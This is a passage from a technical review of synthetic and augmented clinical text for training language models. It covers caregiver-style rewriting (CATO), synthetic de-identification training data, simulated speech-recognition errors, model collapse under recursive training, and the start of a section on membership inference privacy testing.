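For Dr Adams's heart failure notes this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45, or 0.56, and for her 20 other notes it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05, or 5. All four cells of the table then count as 100 notes, and "pleasant" no longer predicts heart failure. But the 40 notes in the two smaller cells now have half of the total weight, so any quirk in them has a large effect. The 400 weighted notes are equivalent to about 144 unweighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

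### Rewriting each note as someone else's

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, fill in the missing notes instead. Wald told HealthITAnalytics that they ask a language model, "How would this note look had Dr. Beth written it?" The method is called CATO, and its text-rewriting version works like this:

1. Take a note, its label and the patient's recorded data, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs.
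2. For each other caregiver, find notes that this person wrote about patients with the same label and similar data.
3. Give a language model the original note and the matched examples, and ask it to rewrite the note in their style.
4. Copy the label to every version. For the caregiver who actually wrote the note, keep the original.
5. Train the classifier to minimise its average loss over all *N* notes and *K* caregivers:

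loss = (1 / *NK*) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(*h*(*x*ᵢ(*c*)), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ(*c*) is note *i* as caregiver *c* would have written it, *y*ᵢ is its label, *h* is the classifier and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In the example, *N* is 400 and *K* is 2, so the average covers 800 notes. Each doctor's style now appears on 200 notes with heart failure and 200 without. The notes still come from only 400 patients, and Feder and colleagues warn against treating the new versions as ordinary extra data.

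The main clinical experiments used a different version of CATO, which works on embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent notes) and produces no text. For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Dr Adams's progress note on Mr Smith is at (2, 1). Her progress note on a similar patient is at (3, 1), and Dr Brown's discharge summary for that patient is at (4, 5). The change from the similar patient's progress note to the discharge summary is (1, 4). Adding this change to Mr Smith's progress note gives (3, 5), an estimate of the embedding of the discharge summary Dr Brown would have written for him. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that similar patients' notes would have changed by the same amount.

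### When the rewrite invents a blood pressure

Both versions of CATO assume that, among patients with the same recorded data, those who saw one caregiver do not differ from those who saw another in any way that would affect the notes. Formally, *X*(*c*) is independent of *C* given *M*, where *X*(*c*) is the note that caregiver *c* would write, *C* is the actual author and *M* is the recorded data.

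Feder and colleagues illustrate the danger with a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always writes down the reading. Suppose this is Dr Adams, and a model has only her notes to imitate:

> Dr Brown's note: 54F, ankle sprain, no fracture. Home w/ crutches.
>
> Rewritten as Dr Adams: Pleasant 54F, BP 168/98. Ankle sprain, no fracture. Home w/ crutches.
>
> Label: hypertension absent

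The model has treated a fact about Dr Adams's patients as a habit of her writing, which creates label noise. Giving the model the patient's actual reading of 118/74 would prevent this error, but it would not help with facts missing from the structured record, such as frailty or trouble at home. Those facts are a large part of the reason for reading notes, so the assumption is least safe where notes are most useful. The method also needs examples to match, so if Dr Adams has never written about a patient without heart failure, there is no way to know what such a note would look like.

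Rewriting can also lose facts. To demonstrate the method without exposing real notes, Feder and colleagues had GPT-4 write a discharge summary and then rewrite it in another doctor's style. The rewritten version leaves out the patient's hypertension and his chest X-ray.

They also prove a bound on the classifier's error when style and diagnosis are unrelated. The bound includes the average distance between the rewritten notes and the notes that each caregiver would really have written, which collecting more notes does not by itself reduce. Simulation results were consistent with this. With 600 training examples and a strong false correlation, augmentation outperformed reweighting even when it made only about a fifth of the correct change in style, but reweighting overtook it with enough data.

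### Results inside and outside the training hospital

Feder and colleagues trained PubMedBERT on MIMIC-III and tested it on more MIMIC notes and on collections they treated as outside hospitals. They compared CATO with reweighting and three invariant learning methods, which aim to make a model rely only on features that work for every caregiver. MMD penalises differences between the model's representations of different groups, IRM searches for features that support the same classifier in every group, and GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing group.

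One task was to find medical conditions in i2b2 notes. CATO raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 over plain PubMedBERT. The other four methods also helped on these outside notes, but less. On MIMIC notes, the only gain was a slight one from naive augmentation, in which a language model wrote more examples. A second task, dividing notes into sections without using the headings, gave the same pattern.

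For a third task, detecting private information left in notes after the removal of names and other standard identifiers, there are exact scores:

| Method | F1 on MIMIC | Precision on i2b2 | Recall on i2b2 | F1 on i2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 79.3 | 53.3 | 90.1 | 66.9 |
| With naive augmentation | 80.4 | 52.9 | 89.6 | 66.5 |
| With reweighting | 79.9 | 56.8 | 91.4 | 70.0 |
| With reweighting and MMD | 79.8 | 56.2 | 91.5 | 69.6 |
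| With CATO | 79.7 | 59.8 | 90.2 | 71.9 |

The original model's F1 was 12.4 points lower on i2b2 than on MIMIC. CATO recovered 5.0 of those points, and reweighting, which needs no generator, recovered 3.1, more than half as much. The rest of the loss may come from differences in patients and record-keeping that changing a note's author does not reproduce. Naive augmentation did best on MIMIC but worst of the five on i2b2, so a team that tested only on MIMIC would have picked it.

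The clearest test of the text-rewriting version used restaurant reviews. Feder and colleagues arranged the training data so that reviews mentioning food tended to have a particular rating, then broke that link in the test data. Accuracy was 0.64 without augmentation, 0.68 with reweighting and 0.75 with GPT-4 rewrites that changed how much the reviewer said about food. Naive augmentation lowered it to 0.62. This is good evidence for the principle, but a discharge summary contains far more facts that a rewrite could get wrong.

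Other researchers remove hospital-specific patterns from the model instead of from the notes. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a training method that makes a patient's hospital harder to identify from the model's internal representations. At a hospital left out of training, AUC rose by 2.3 points and calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and actual risk, fell by 29%. Pretraining on more data gave no such advantage.

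### Protecting the medical facts

*Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* addresses lost and invented facts. As described earlier, a small tagger lists a note's medical terms, and the rewriting model has to preserve them. In the table below, the biomedical model is BioMistral, and the CATO prompt is an instruction to change only the writing style. Readmission and mortality scores are accuracies. Length-of-stay scores are root mean squared errors in days, so lower is better.

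| Downstream model and augmentation | Readmission | Mortality | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, none | 0.526 | 0.911 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3, plain paraphrase | 0.520 | 0.907 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-3, biomedical model | 0.535 | 0.912 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-3, CATO prompt | 0.552 | 0.910 | 18.7 |
| Qwen-3, synonyms | 0.524 | 0.902 | 17.6 |
| Qwen-3, expert-guided | 0.599 | 0.917 | 15.6 |
| BERT, none | 0.721 | 0.897 | 15.4 |
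| BERT, plain paraphrase | 0.736 | 0.916 | 13.6 |
| BERT, biomedical model | 0.729 | 0.912 | 14.0 |
| BERT, CATO prompt | 0.730 | 0.923 | 13.5 |
| BERT, synonyms | 0.722 | 0.900 | 15.0 |
| BERT, expert-guided | 0.757 | 0.929 | 13.1 |

Expert guidance scored best in every column, but the mortality results mean little because Qwen-3 scored 0.901 before any training on the task, and the differences between methods are smaller than its standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. The gains on readmission are more convincing. The improvement in BERT's length-of-stay error is also more convincing, with standard errors below 0.1 for both expert guidance and the CATO prompt, but an error of 13 days is still too large for planning beds.

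The researchers suggest that expert guidance is especially useful when hospitals differ, but they did not test on another hospital. All the training and test notes came from MIMIC-III. This also makes the comparison with CATO less informative, because Feder and colleagues designed CATO for outside hospitals and found no benefit from it inside the training hospital. The CATO baseline was also a prompt to a small model rather than the embedding method behind Feder and colleagues' main clinical results.

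However, the comparison shows that rewriting for style with the CATO prompt added more unsupported concepts than plain paraphrasing. Three nurses marked the critical content in 26 discharge summaries. By their annotations, the CATO prompt preserved 69% of critical concepts and added unsupported ones equal to 39% of the original number. The plain paraphrase preserved 63% and added 34%, while expert guidance preserved 79% and added 20%. In one published sample, the CATO prompt gave a pneumonia patient "a strong desire to return to his normal activities", which the original never mentions. Even with expert guidance, the tagger cannot protect an important sentence that contains no medical term.

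### Synthetic training notes in a different clinic

The best direct evidence on synthetic notes in a new setting comes from de-identification. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) compares two Dutch-language models with the same compact architecture, one trained on 4,470 annotated notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other only on synthetic notes. The study tested how well each model found identifying text in real notes from that hospital and from a Belgian general practice.

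| Measure | Hospital-trained | Synthetic-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying text found, hospital notes | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Identifying text found, general-practice notes | 87.0% | 90.3% |
| Other text wrongly removed, general-practice notes | 0.29% | 1.22% |
| Correct type of identifier, general-practice notes | 89.8% | 79.3% |

The hospital-trained model did better on text from its own hospital, but the synthetic-trained model found more identifying information in the general practice text, a difference of 3.3 points (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.2). Some of that difference may come from flagging text more readily, since the synthetic-trained model also removed four times as much harmless text. Losing that text may be acceptable in exchange for better privacy.

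A further test suggests that the hospital-trained model had partly learned local formatting. Hellemans and colleagues changed one feature of the test notes at a time, such as the date format or the capitalisation of names. Recall fell by an average of 2.96 points for the hospital-trained model and 1.25 for the synthetic-trained one. The largest drop was 19.2 points, for the hospital-trained model when the format of patient names changed. The obvious next experiment is to train one model on both kinds of notes, which this comparison did not include.

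### Noisy input is different from noisy labels

Formatting is a mild form of a wider problem, which is that real clinical text is messy. Messy text and wrong labels are both called noise, but they need opposite treatment:

| Training text | Label | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "pt denies chset pian" | Chest pain absent | Noisy input, correct label |
| "Patient reports chest pain" | Chest pain absent | Clean input, wrong label |

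Researchers deliberately add typing errors to training examples so that the model learns to interpret misspelled text correctly. Examples with wrong labels teach the model the wrong answer, and a model that copes well with misspellings has no protection against them. Both problems occur together when a typing error removes the evidence for the correct label, as when the typist leaves out "denies".

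Poulett and colleagues add realistic typing errors and abbreviations to their synthetic notes after generating them. A program swaps neighbouring letters, replaces characters with ones from adjacent keys, drops characters and doubles spaces. Each invented member of staff has their own typo rate, which is realistic but gives every author a recognisable style. If the worst typist happened to see most of the heart failure patients, a model could wrongly learn to associate that style with heart failure. The team first added abbreviations by replacing phrases from a clinician's list, but some did not fit the sentence, so a language model now adds them.

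Ambiguous abbreviations deserve extra effort in data augmentation. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 500 scenarios with three kinds of disturbance: untidy narratives, missing details and ambiguous abbreviations. The abbreviations caused the largest drop in safety scores for every method.

Two of Apartsin and Aperstein's case studies measured the effect of noise more directly. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote 1,200 tidy symptom descriptions to include repetition, digressions and personal stories, and classifiers assigned each description to one of 24 diseases.

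| Noise in the description | Naive Bayes | BERT | ClinicalBERT | FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Heavy | 77.5% | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

BERT was the most accurate model on clean text and almost the worst under heavy noise. ClinicalBERT did better under heavy noise than under medium noise, which suggests that small differences in this table are unreliable.

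The second case study used 8,556 synthetic ambulance reports, some of which were converted to audio and transcribed by speech recognition to introduce realistic errors. Leaving the noisy reports out of training lowered macro F1 by 6.6 points for choosing the care area and by 10.6 for choosing the specialty. Part of that drop may be due to the smaller training set. The test reports were also synthetic, so they contained the same kind of noise as the training reports.

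### Mixed languages and the look of real notes

Many clinicians mix two languages in their notes. Hebrew notes are full of English drug names, and Korean doctors often combine Korean and English. A generator that writes in only one language gives the downstream model no examples of this mixing.

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the surface form of clinical notes as well as their meaning. They had a model write notes from reports of adverse drug reactions in FAERS, a US database. They tested prompts with and without expert advice, and compared showing the model examples, having several models work together, and using a feedback loop. The feedback loop came closest to real notes, with a mean BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning) of 0.885 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.344 between the word frequencies of synthetic and real notes.

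That divergence usually runs from 0, when word frequencies are identical, to 1, when the notes have no words in common. If real notes used "pt" 80% of the time and "patient" 20%, and synthetic notes did the reverse, the divergence for those two words would be 0.28. On that scale, even the best method's 0.344 is a clear difference in vocabulary. Neither number measures whether a classifier trained on the notes does better on real notes.

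Wording and style also matter when a model moves between hospitals. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on brain-wave recordings. On one site's test recordings, a model trained at another site scored 0.36 for word overlap, compared with 0.56 for a model trained locally. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, fell only from 0.87 to 0.80. The researchers see this as a sign that the meaning largely carried over between sites but the reporting style did not. That is plausible, but the small fall is weak evidence because BERTScore tends to stay high even for loosely related texts.

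### Simulating speech-recognition errors

Software that turns a recorded consultation into a note depends on automatic speech recognition, and recognition mistakes carry over into the note. The usual measure of these mistakes is word error rate, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If "I took a Tylenol" becomes "I shook tie-and-all", two words are wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is three errors in four words, or 75%.

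Speech recognisers make many errors on clinical speech. In *ASCRIBE* (2026), a recogniser fine-tuned on Thai clinical speech still had a word error rate of 29%. In India, where patients and doctors may switch languages mid-consultation, *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) warns that software can also attribute words to the wrong speaker, turning a patient's complaint into a doctor's finding. *Beyond WER* (2026) compares clean and noisy recordings of the same dialogue with the note-writing model's settings fixed. Background noise can make the recogniser invent speech, and unsupported symptoms or drugs then appear in the note.

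Training a note-writing model to cope with such errors would normally require many recorded consultations, which are rarely available. Binici, Kashyap and colleagues (2024), in *MEDSAGE*, simulate the errors instead:

1. Run the speech recogniser on a few recorded consultations and align its output with human transcripts. Count how often it makes errors and what share are substitutions, deletions and insertions.
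2. Take a clean dialogue with no recording and mark words at random in the same proportions. With an error rate of 44%, about 440 words in 1,000 get an error.
3. Delete the words chosen for deletion. Put curly brackets around the words to be replaced with similar-sounding ones, and a tag wherever an extra word should go.
4. Show a language model pairs of real and misheard sentences, and have it carry out the marked errors.
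5. Fine-tune the note-writing model on a mixture of clean and noisy dialogues.

The training dialogues were 1,000 synthetic conversations from the NoteChat collection. The test used speech recognisers' transcripts of 57 role-played consultations. The scores below are F1 for the medical terms in the resulting notes.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
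| None, transcript first cleaned by Llama | 15.3 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| Clean dialogues only | 20.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 |
| With one noisy version per clean dialogue | 20.9 | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| With two noisy versions | 22.8 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| With three noisy versions | 22.5 | 22.1 | 21.0 |

The headline gain of 16.4% is a relative improvement over Mistral without fine-tuning, equal to 3.4 points in absolute terms. Training on clean dialogues is the fairer baseline, and the best noisy mixture beat it by 2.4 points for Llama, 1.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Mistral. Mistral's gain is large mainly because training on clean dialogues had made the model worse. Using a language model to repair the transcript first made results worse in every case, possibly because small models introduce made-up medical terms when cleaning up text.

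The simulation's error rates and example sentences came from the same 57 consultations used for testing, an advantage it would lack in a new clinic. Binici and colleagues showed that random word corruption damages notes far more than real recognition errors do, while their simulated errors do about as much damage as real ones. But they did not train a model on randomly corrupted dialogues, so it is unclear how much the realism of the simulated errors contributed.

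The simulated errors are also not entirely realistic. In the published sample, the actual recogniser turned "throat or redness" into real but wrong words, "throws or readiness". The language model produced "throt or reddness". These are spelling mistakes, which a speaker cannot make, and the original words are easier to work out from them.

Simulated deletions can also create label noise. If the only mention of a drug is deleted from the dialogue while the target note still lists it, the model learns to write down drugs that nobody mentioned. Binici and colleagues tell the generator not to insert new drug names or symptoms, but they place no similar limit on the random deletions.

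A better speech recogniser may be the simpler solution where a hospital can run one. Without fine-tuning, Llama scored 22.1 on human transcripts, 21.4 on those from Whisper-large and 17.0 on those from the much smaller Wav2vec2-base. Whisper-large still got a quarter of the words wrong, so most of its errors must have been in words that did not matter for the note.

### How often the test text is authentic

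Tests on authentic text are still rare. Of the thirteen case studies in Apartsin and Aperstein's survey of clinical communication, only the study of medication questions described earlier had an authentic test set. None of the thirteen trained a model on synthetic text alone and tested it on authentic text. Apartsin and Aperstein call this kind of transfer the field's central open question.

In the Dutch de-identification study, the model trained on synthetic notes was less accurate on real ones. It found 99.8% of identifying text in other synthetic notes, 96.1% in real hospital notes and 90.3% in notes from the general practice. The share it missed rose from 0.2% in synthetic notes to 9.7% in the general practice notes.

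## Training models repeatedly on their own clinical text

Almost all the experiments described so far generate synthetic text once and use it to train a downstream model. If each new generator is instead trained on the previous one's output, it inherits that generator's omissions. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. This matters to hospitals because software now drafts part of the patient record, and future models will learn from those records.

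### How a rare finding disappears

Suppose a collection has 500 notes and one of them reports a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A generator that reproduces frequencies perfectly gives each new note a 1 in 500 chance of reporting one. If it writes 500 notes, the chance that none reports a pneumothorax is (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a second generator trained only on those notes has no examples of the finding and no basis for reporting it. The same is true of every later generator trained only on the previous one's notes.

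The finding may also become more common by chance, since the 500 new notes could include two or three cases. The average frequency over many such chains stays at 1 in 500, but only because a few chains with several cases offset the many that have lost the finding.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this happens. If λ of the original notes contain the finding, the chance of having lost it after *k* rounds is approximately:

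exp(−λ*g*ₖ), where *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−*g*ₖ)

For a finding in 1 of 500 notes, this gives:

| Notes in each round | Original notes with the finding | Lost after one round | Lost after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 37% | 69% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 2.4% |

Chance alone is therefore a serious threat only in small collections. But the formula applies only when generators sample from the model's original probabilities, and most use settings that favour likely words. Suppose that before the word "pneumothorax" a model gives "no" a probability of 99.8% and "small" a probability of 0.2%. A temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates differences in probability, lowers the chance of "small" from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 7,150. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the most likely words that together reach 95% of the probability, so it excludes "small"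 altogether. A finding that depends on this choice would then disappear in one round, however many notes the model wrote.

Decoding settings make a large difference in practice. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) repeatedly trained two small models on their own continuations of Wikipedia articles. After nine rounds, the perplexity of one model, SmolLM2, on real text had risen from 13.4 to 14.8 when sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities, to 23.7 with a temperature of 0.9, and to 90.2 when the model always chose the most likely word. The older GPT-2's perplexity doubled from 29 to 59 even with unmodified probabilities.

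### Four generations of synthetic notes

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, ran the loop on clinical text:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on real notes. This is generation 0.
2. Have it write a synthetic training set of the same size.
3. Return to the original pretrained model and fine-tune it only on the synthetic notes.
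4. Repeat until four generations have learned from synthetic text.

Restarting from the original model means that any decline must come from the training text and not from repeated fine-tuning of the same model.

One experiment used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 790 i2b2 notes from several specialties.

| Generation | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
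|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

The first round removed 29% of the medical terms but only 4% of the words, so a check on overall vocabulary would have missed the loss. With about 630 training notes, many terms probably appeared only once or twice, and the sampling formula predicts that terms this rare are lost quickly.

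The same model did even worse on 216,307 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC. Vocabulary fell from 12,078 distinct words to about 200, and 95% of the final reports followed one narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures did not appear in the generation 4 sample, but pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged heart still did.

Chance cannot explain these losses. A finding in 1 of 500 reports would appear more than 400 times in a collection of this size and, by the formula, would almost certainly not disappear within four rounds. The sampling settings are a more likely cause, because He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95, the values in the example above. They did not run the loop with faithful sampling, so it is unclear how much of the collapse would remain without those settings.

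For ophthalmology, they fine-tuned the much larger Qwen3-8B on notes about glaucoma patients from a hospital in Beijing, using 800 of 1,000 notes for training. Vocabulary rose from 11,195 distinct words to 37,456, but the new words were mostly irrelevant to the patients, so judging diversity by the number of distinct words would have been misleading. Terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, and drug names such as timolol and latanoprost gradually disappeared.

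It is hard to say why the vocabulary moved in opposite directions, because the model, the specialty and the sampling settings all differed. Qwen3-8B ran with a penalty for repeating words, which may have pushed it towards unusual ones. However, a larger version of GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions with the same penalty, and its vocabulary shrank.

### Real patient details did not prevent the decline

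The discharge instructions came from a more realistic test. In every generation, the model wrote advice for a real patient based on that patient's diagnoses and medications. Only the example instructions it learned from were synthetic. Useful advice, such as when to take a drug or return to hospital, still fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words. By generation 4, the instructions contained nearly twice as much stock language as useful advice.

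Using real X-rays did not prevent the collapse either. R2GenGPT wrote reports on the same 9,781 chest images in every round, while its training reports became synthetic. The share of distinct reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9% by generation 4. The false reassurance rate, the share of reports that declared "no acute findings" despite a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. These results may overstate the danger for other systems because R2GenGPT used beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall. Beam search was one of the two methods that caused the fastest collapse in the experiments by Drayson and colleagues.

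One X-ray result is hard to believe. The final reports supposedly identified a pneumothorax in 95.2% of images, yet 95.2% of the reports also classified the image as normal. The pneumothorax count may have included the phrase "no pneumothorax", in which case it measured the spread of a stock phrase rather than invented diagnoses.

A correct count of mentions can still be misleading. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, ran a similar loop on small pictures of clothing, adding some fresh real pictures in each round. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The equivalent in clinical text would be notes that still mention heart failure but no longer describe a recognisable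 case of it.

### What physicians had to rewrite

He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. Four models had each written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which model had written which.

| Synthetic training rounds before the model wrote the summary | Text changed | Generated text kept |
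|---|---|---|
| None (trained on real summaries) | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| One | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| Two or three | 87.6% on average | Under 22% |

The increase after one round is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the first model runs from 46.9% to 66.7%. The later increase is too large to be due to chance. But physicians had to change more than half the text even when the model was trained on real summaries, so it was already a poor writing tool before it was trained on its own output. A stronger model might decline more slowly or start from a level where the same decline does less harm.

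### Real data, more data and filtering

To test remedies, He and colleagues ran GPT-2 through four more generations, starting with 5,000 radiology reports. One remedy replaced part of each synthetic training set with real reports, keeping the total at 5,000. Another used only synthetic reports but increased their number each round, up to 25,000. The third combined 25% real reports with a filter. The starting model had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real reports.

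| Training reports in each round | Perplexity on real reports, generation 4 | Distinct words in its output |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 | 62 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 75% real | 6.2 | – |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |

Replacing a quarter of the synthetic reports with real ones prevented nearly all of the rise in perplexity, but the model's own writing still used only a few dozen distinct words. The paper gives two different starting vocabularies for these experiments, 3,611 and 6,025 words, so the word counts are only a rough guide, but every count in the table is far smaller than either. A model can therefore learn to predict real reports fairly well and still produce output that would make very poor training data. He and colleagues suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be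 real.

Adding more synthetic reports did not help. He et al. conclude that it accelerated the decline, but the evidence is weak because the perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209. A larger sample reduces the risk of losing a finding by chance, but it cannot restore one the generator no longer produces.

Unlike the label filters described earlier, this filter selected reports by similarity, using numerical representations from a separate model, GPT-2 Large. The researchers kept the 75% of synthetic reports closest to real ones and favoured real reports that were unlike the others. With the share of real data held at 25%, filtering raised the frequency of medical terms from 48.8% to 64.7% of its original level and more than doubled the vocabulary. Much of this gain may come from favouring unusual real reports, because keeping the synthetic reports closest to real ones tends to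 discard unusual cases. The experiment did not test the two steps separately.

After four rounds of training on only synthetic text, the model's perplexity was 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones. Testing it only on generated reports would have made it look nearly perfect.

### Rephrasing the same notes five times

A generator can also process its own output without any retraining. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, the study behind the SynNotes corpus, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had a language model rephrase notes over five rounds, with each round after the first rephrasing the previous output. They trained new downstream models on the notes from each round. Readmission prediction stayed stable. ICD coding declined gradually, sometimes by a large margin, but never collapsed.

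The ICD result is more informative than the readmission result, since the readmission classifier was weak even on the original notes. The decline may have been gradual because each rewrite lost only some of the details. If each rewrite has an 80% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has a 33% chance of surviving five rewrites. The real figure may well be higher, since a detail that survives the first rewrite is probably one the model tends to keep.

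Liu and colleagues point to two differences between their setup and model collapse. Their generator never changed, so leaving osteoporosis out of one patient's note did not make the generator less likely to mention it in another's. Each rewrite also had a source text, which kept the model from drifting into unrelated content. But after the first round, the source was the previous paraphrase, not the original note, so a lost detail could not return.

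The unchanged generator was probably more important than the patient-specific input. The models that wrote discharge instructions and X-ray reports also had patient-specific input in every round, but they still collapsed after training on synthetic examples.

Even without retraining, a model can introduce errors that build up in one direction. Belem and colleagues had language models repeatedly paraphrase sentences from MIMIC chest X-ray reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences sound more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain hardly changed.

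Repeated rephrasing may not add much variety either. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that a model set to choose the most likely word each time soon returns to sentences it has already written. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced more distinct sentences, and across their experiments diversity could rise or fall depending on the settings and the starting sentence.

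### What changes when the real notes stay

The closed loop discards its real notes after generation 0, whereas ordinary augmentation keeps them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that, in a series of simple linear models, error grows steadily with each round if new synthetic data replace the old data, but stays below a fixed limit if all the real and synthetic data accumulate.

The reason is easiest to see when the model only has to estimate an average. Let the error from one batch of real data be 1 unit. If each new batch replaces the last, every round adds another unit, so the error after four synthetic rounds is 5. If the batches accumulate, the second batch is only half of the training data and adds (1/2)² of a unit, the third adds (1/3)², and so on:

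1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 = 1.46

The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit.

Other theoretical work is less reassuring. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This disagreement is partly about definitions. A model whose error stays below a limit has not collapsed in the sense of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, but it may still gain nothing from more data. *Position* (2025) also points out that the share of real data in an accumulating dataset shrinks towards zero, so keeping that share fixed can be enough to prevent collapse but is not necessary.

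None of the remedies that He and colleagues tested on text truly accumulated data. Their mixed training sets replaced real reports with synthetic ones to keep the total fixed, whereas augmentation keeps all the real notes and adds synthetic ones. The closed-loop results are therefore poor evidence against augmentation. In the SynNotes study, adding a single round of rephrased notes to real ones improved the coding of rare diagnoses, even though the rephrased notes had lost details.

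Adding synthetic data does not always help, though, even when the real data is kept. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained X-ray classifiers on 1,000 real images, with or without 4,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic images improved results for some conditions and worsened them for others, with no clear pattern.

Repeated training is more relevant to projects that train on synthetic notes alone, the most common design in Rao and colleagues' review. In the i2b2 experiment, 29% of medical terms disappeared in the first round, so a team can lose rare findings without repeating the process. The risk grows if a hospital releases only synthetic notes and another team trains its own generator on them, because the second team has no real notes to add back.

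### AI-written text in patient records

Hospitals that use generative AI could train later models on its output without planning to, because some of the text in their records will have come from it. According to figures that He and colleagues cite, 31.5% of US hospitals had already introduced generative AI into clinical work by 2024, and another 24.7% planned to do so soon.

This loop would be much weaker than the one in the experiments because new notes add to older ones instead of replacing them, clinicians can correct the drafts, and each draft concerns an actual patient with new symptoms and test results. But older notes cannot describe new drugs or diseases, so a future model might have only AI-assisted text to learn from on those topics.

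In the viewpoint article *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) proposes marking every AI-assisted entry in a patient's record. The record system would automatically add a tamper-evident signature or a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, so that developers could later exclude those entries from training. The signature seems safer, since a physician's edits to a draft may disturb the pattern. Hospitals would also keep separate "Human Vaults" of physician-verified documents written without generative AI, such as signed discharge summaries and pathology reports.

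Shih acknowledges that the danger to patients is still theoretical and that the proposal has drawbacks. Older record systems would need expensive changes, and excluding AI-assisted entries would leave less text for training. The vaults could preserve historical biases, and busy physicians might approve documents without reading them properly. Marking entries is worthwhile even if the danger proves small, because identifying where a text came from is much easier at the time of writing than years later.

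Drayson and colleagues trained a detector to estimate whether text of unknown origin was machine-written, then used its estimates to choose training examples. This prevented model collapse in their experiments and improved performance when there was enough human-written text. However, they tested it on Wikipedia articles, and a clinical note drafted by a model and edited by a physician would be harder to classify.

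## Testing whether synthetic notes reveal whose records were used

A hospital that cannot share its real notes may want to share synthetic ones. The privacy risk to patients depends on how the generator used real notes. If an off-the-shelf model writes a note from the prompt "heart failure, no pneumonia", the note doesn't draw on any particular hospital's patient records unless they were in the model's pretraining text. A rephrased note draws on the original patient's record, and a note from a generator fine-tuned on hospital records draws on those records.

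The usual test for this risk is membership inference, an attack used to determine whether a given record was used to build a model or dataset. Records that were used are called members.

### What the attacker holds and what membership reveals

According to *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, an attacker needs access to the target model, a record of the person in question (perhaps from a cyberattack), and computers running models based on the same type of data. The attack relies on models being slightly more confident about examples they were trained on. If the target model gives a patient's diagnosis a probability of 97% and similar models give it 80%, the patient's record was probably in the training data.

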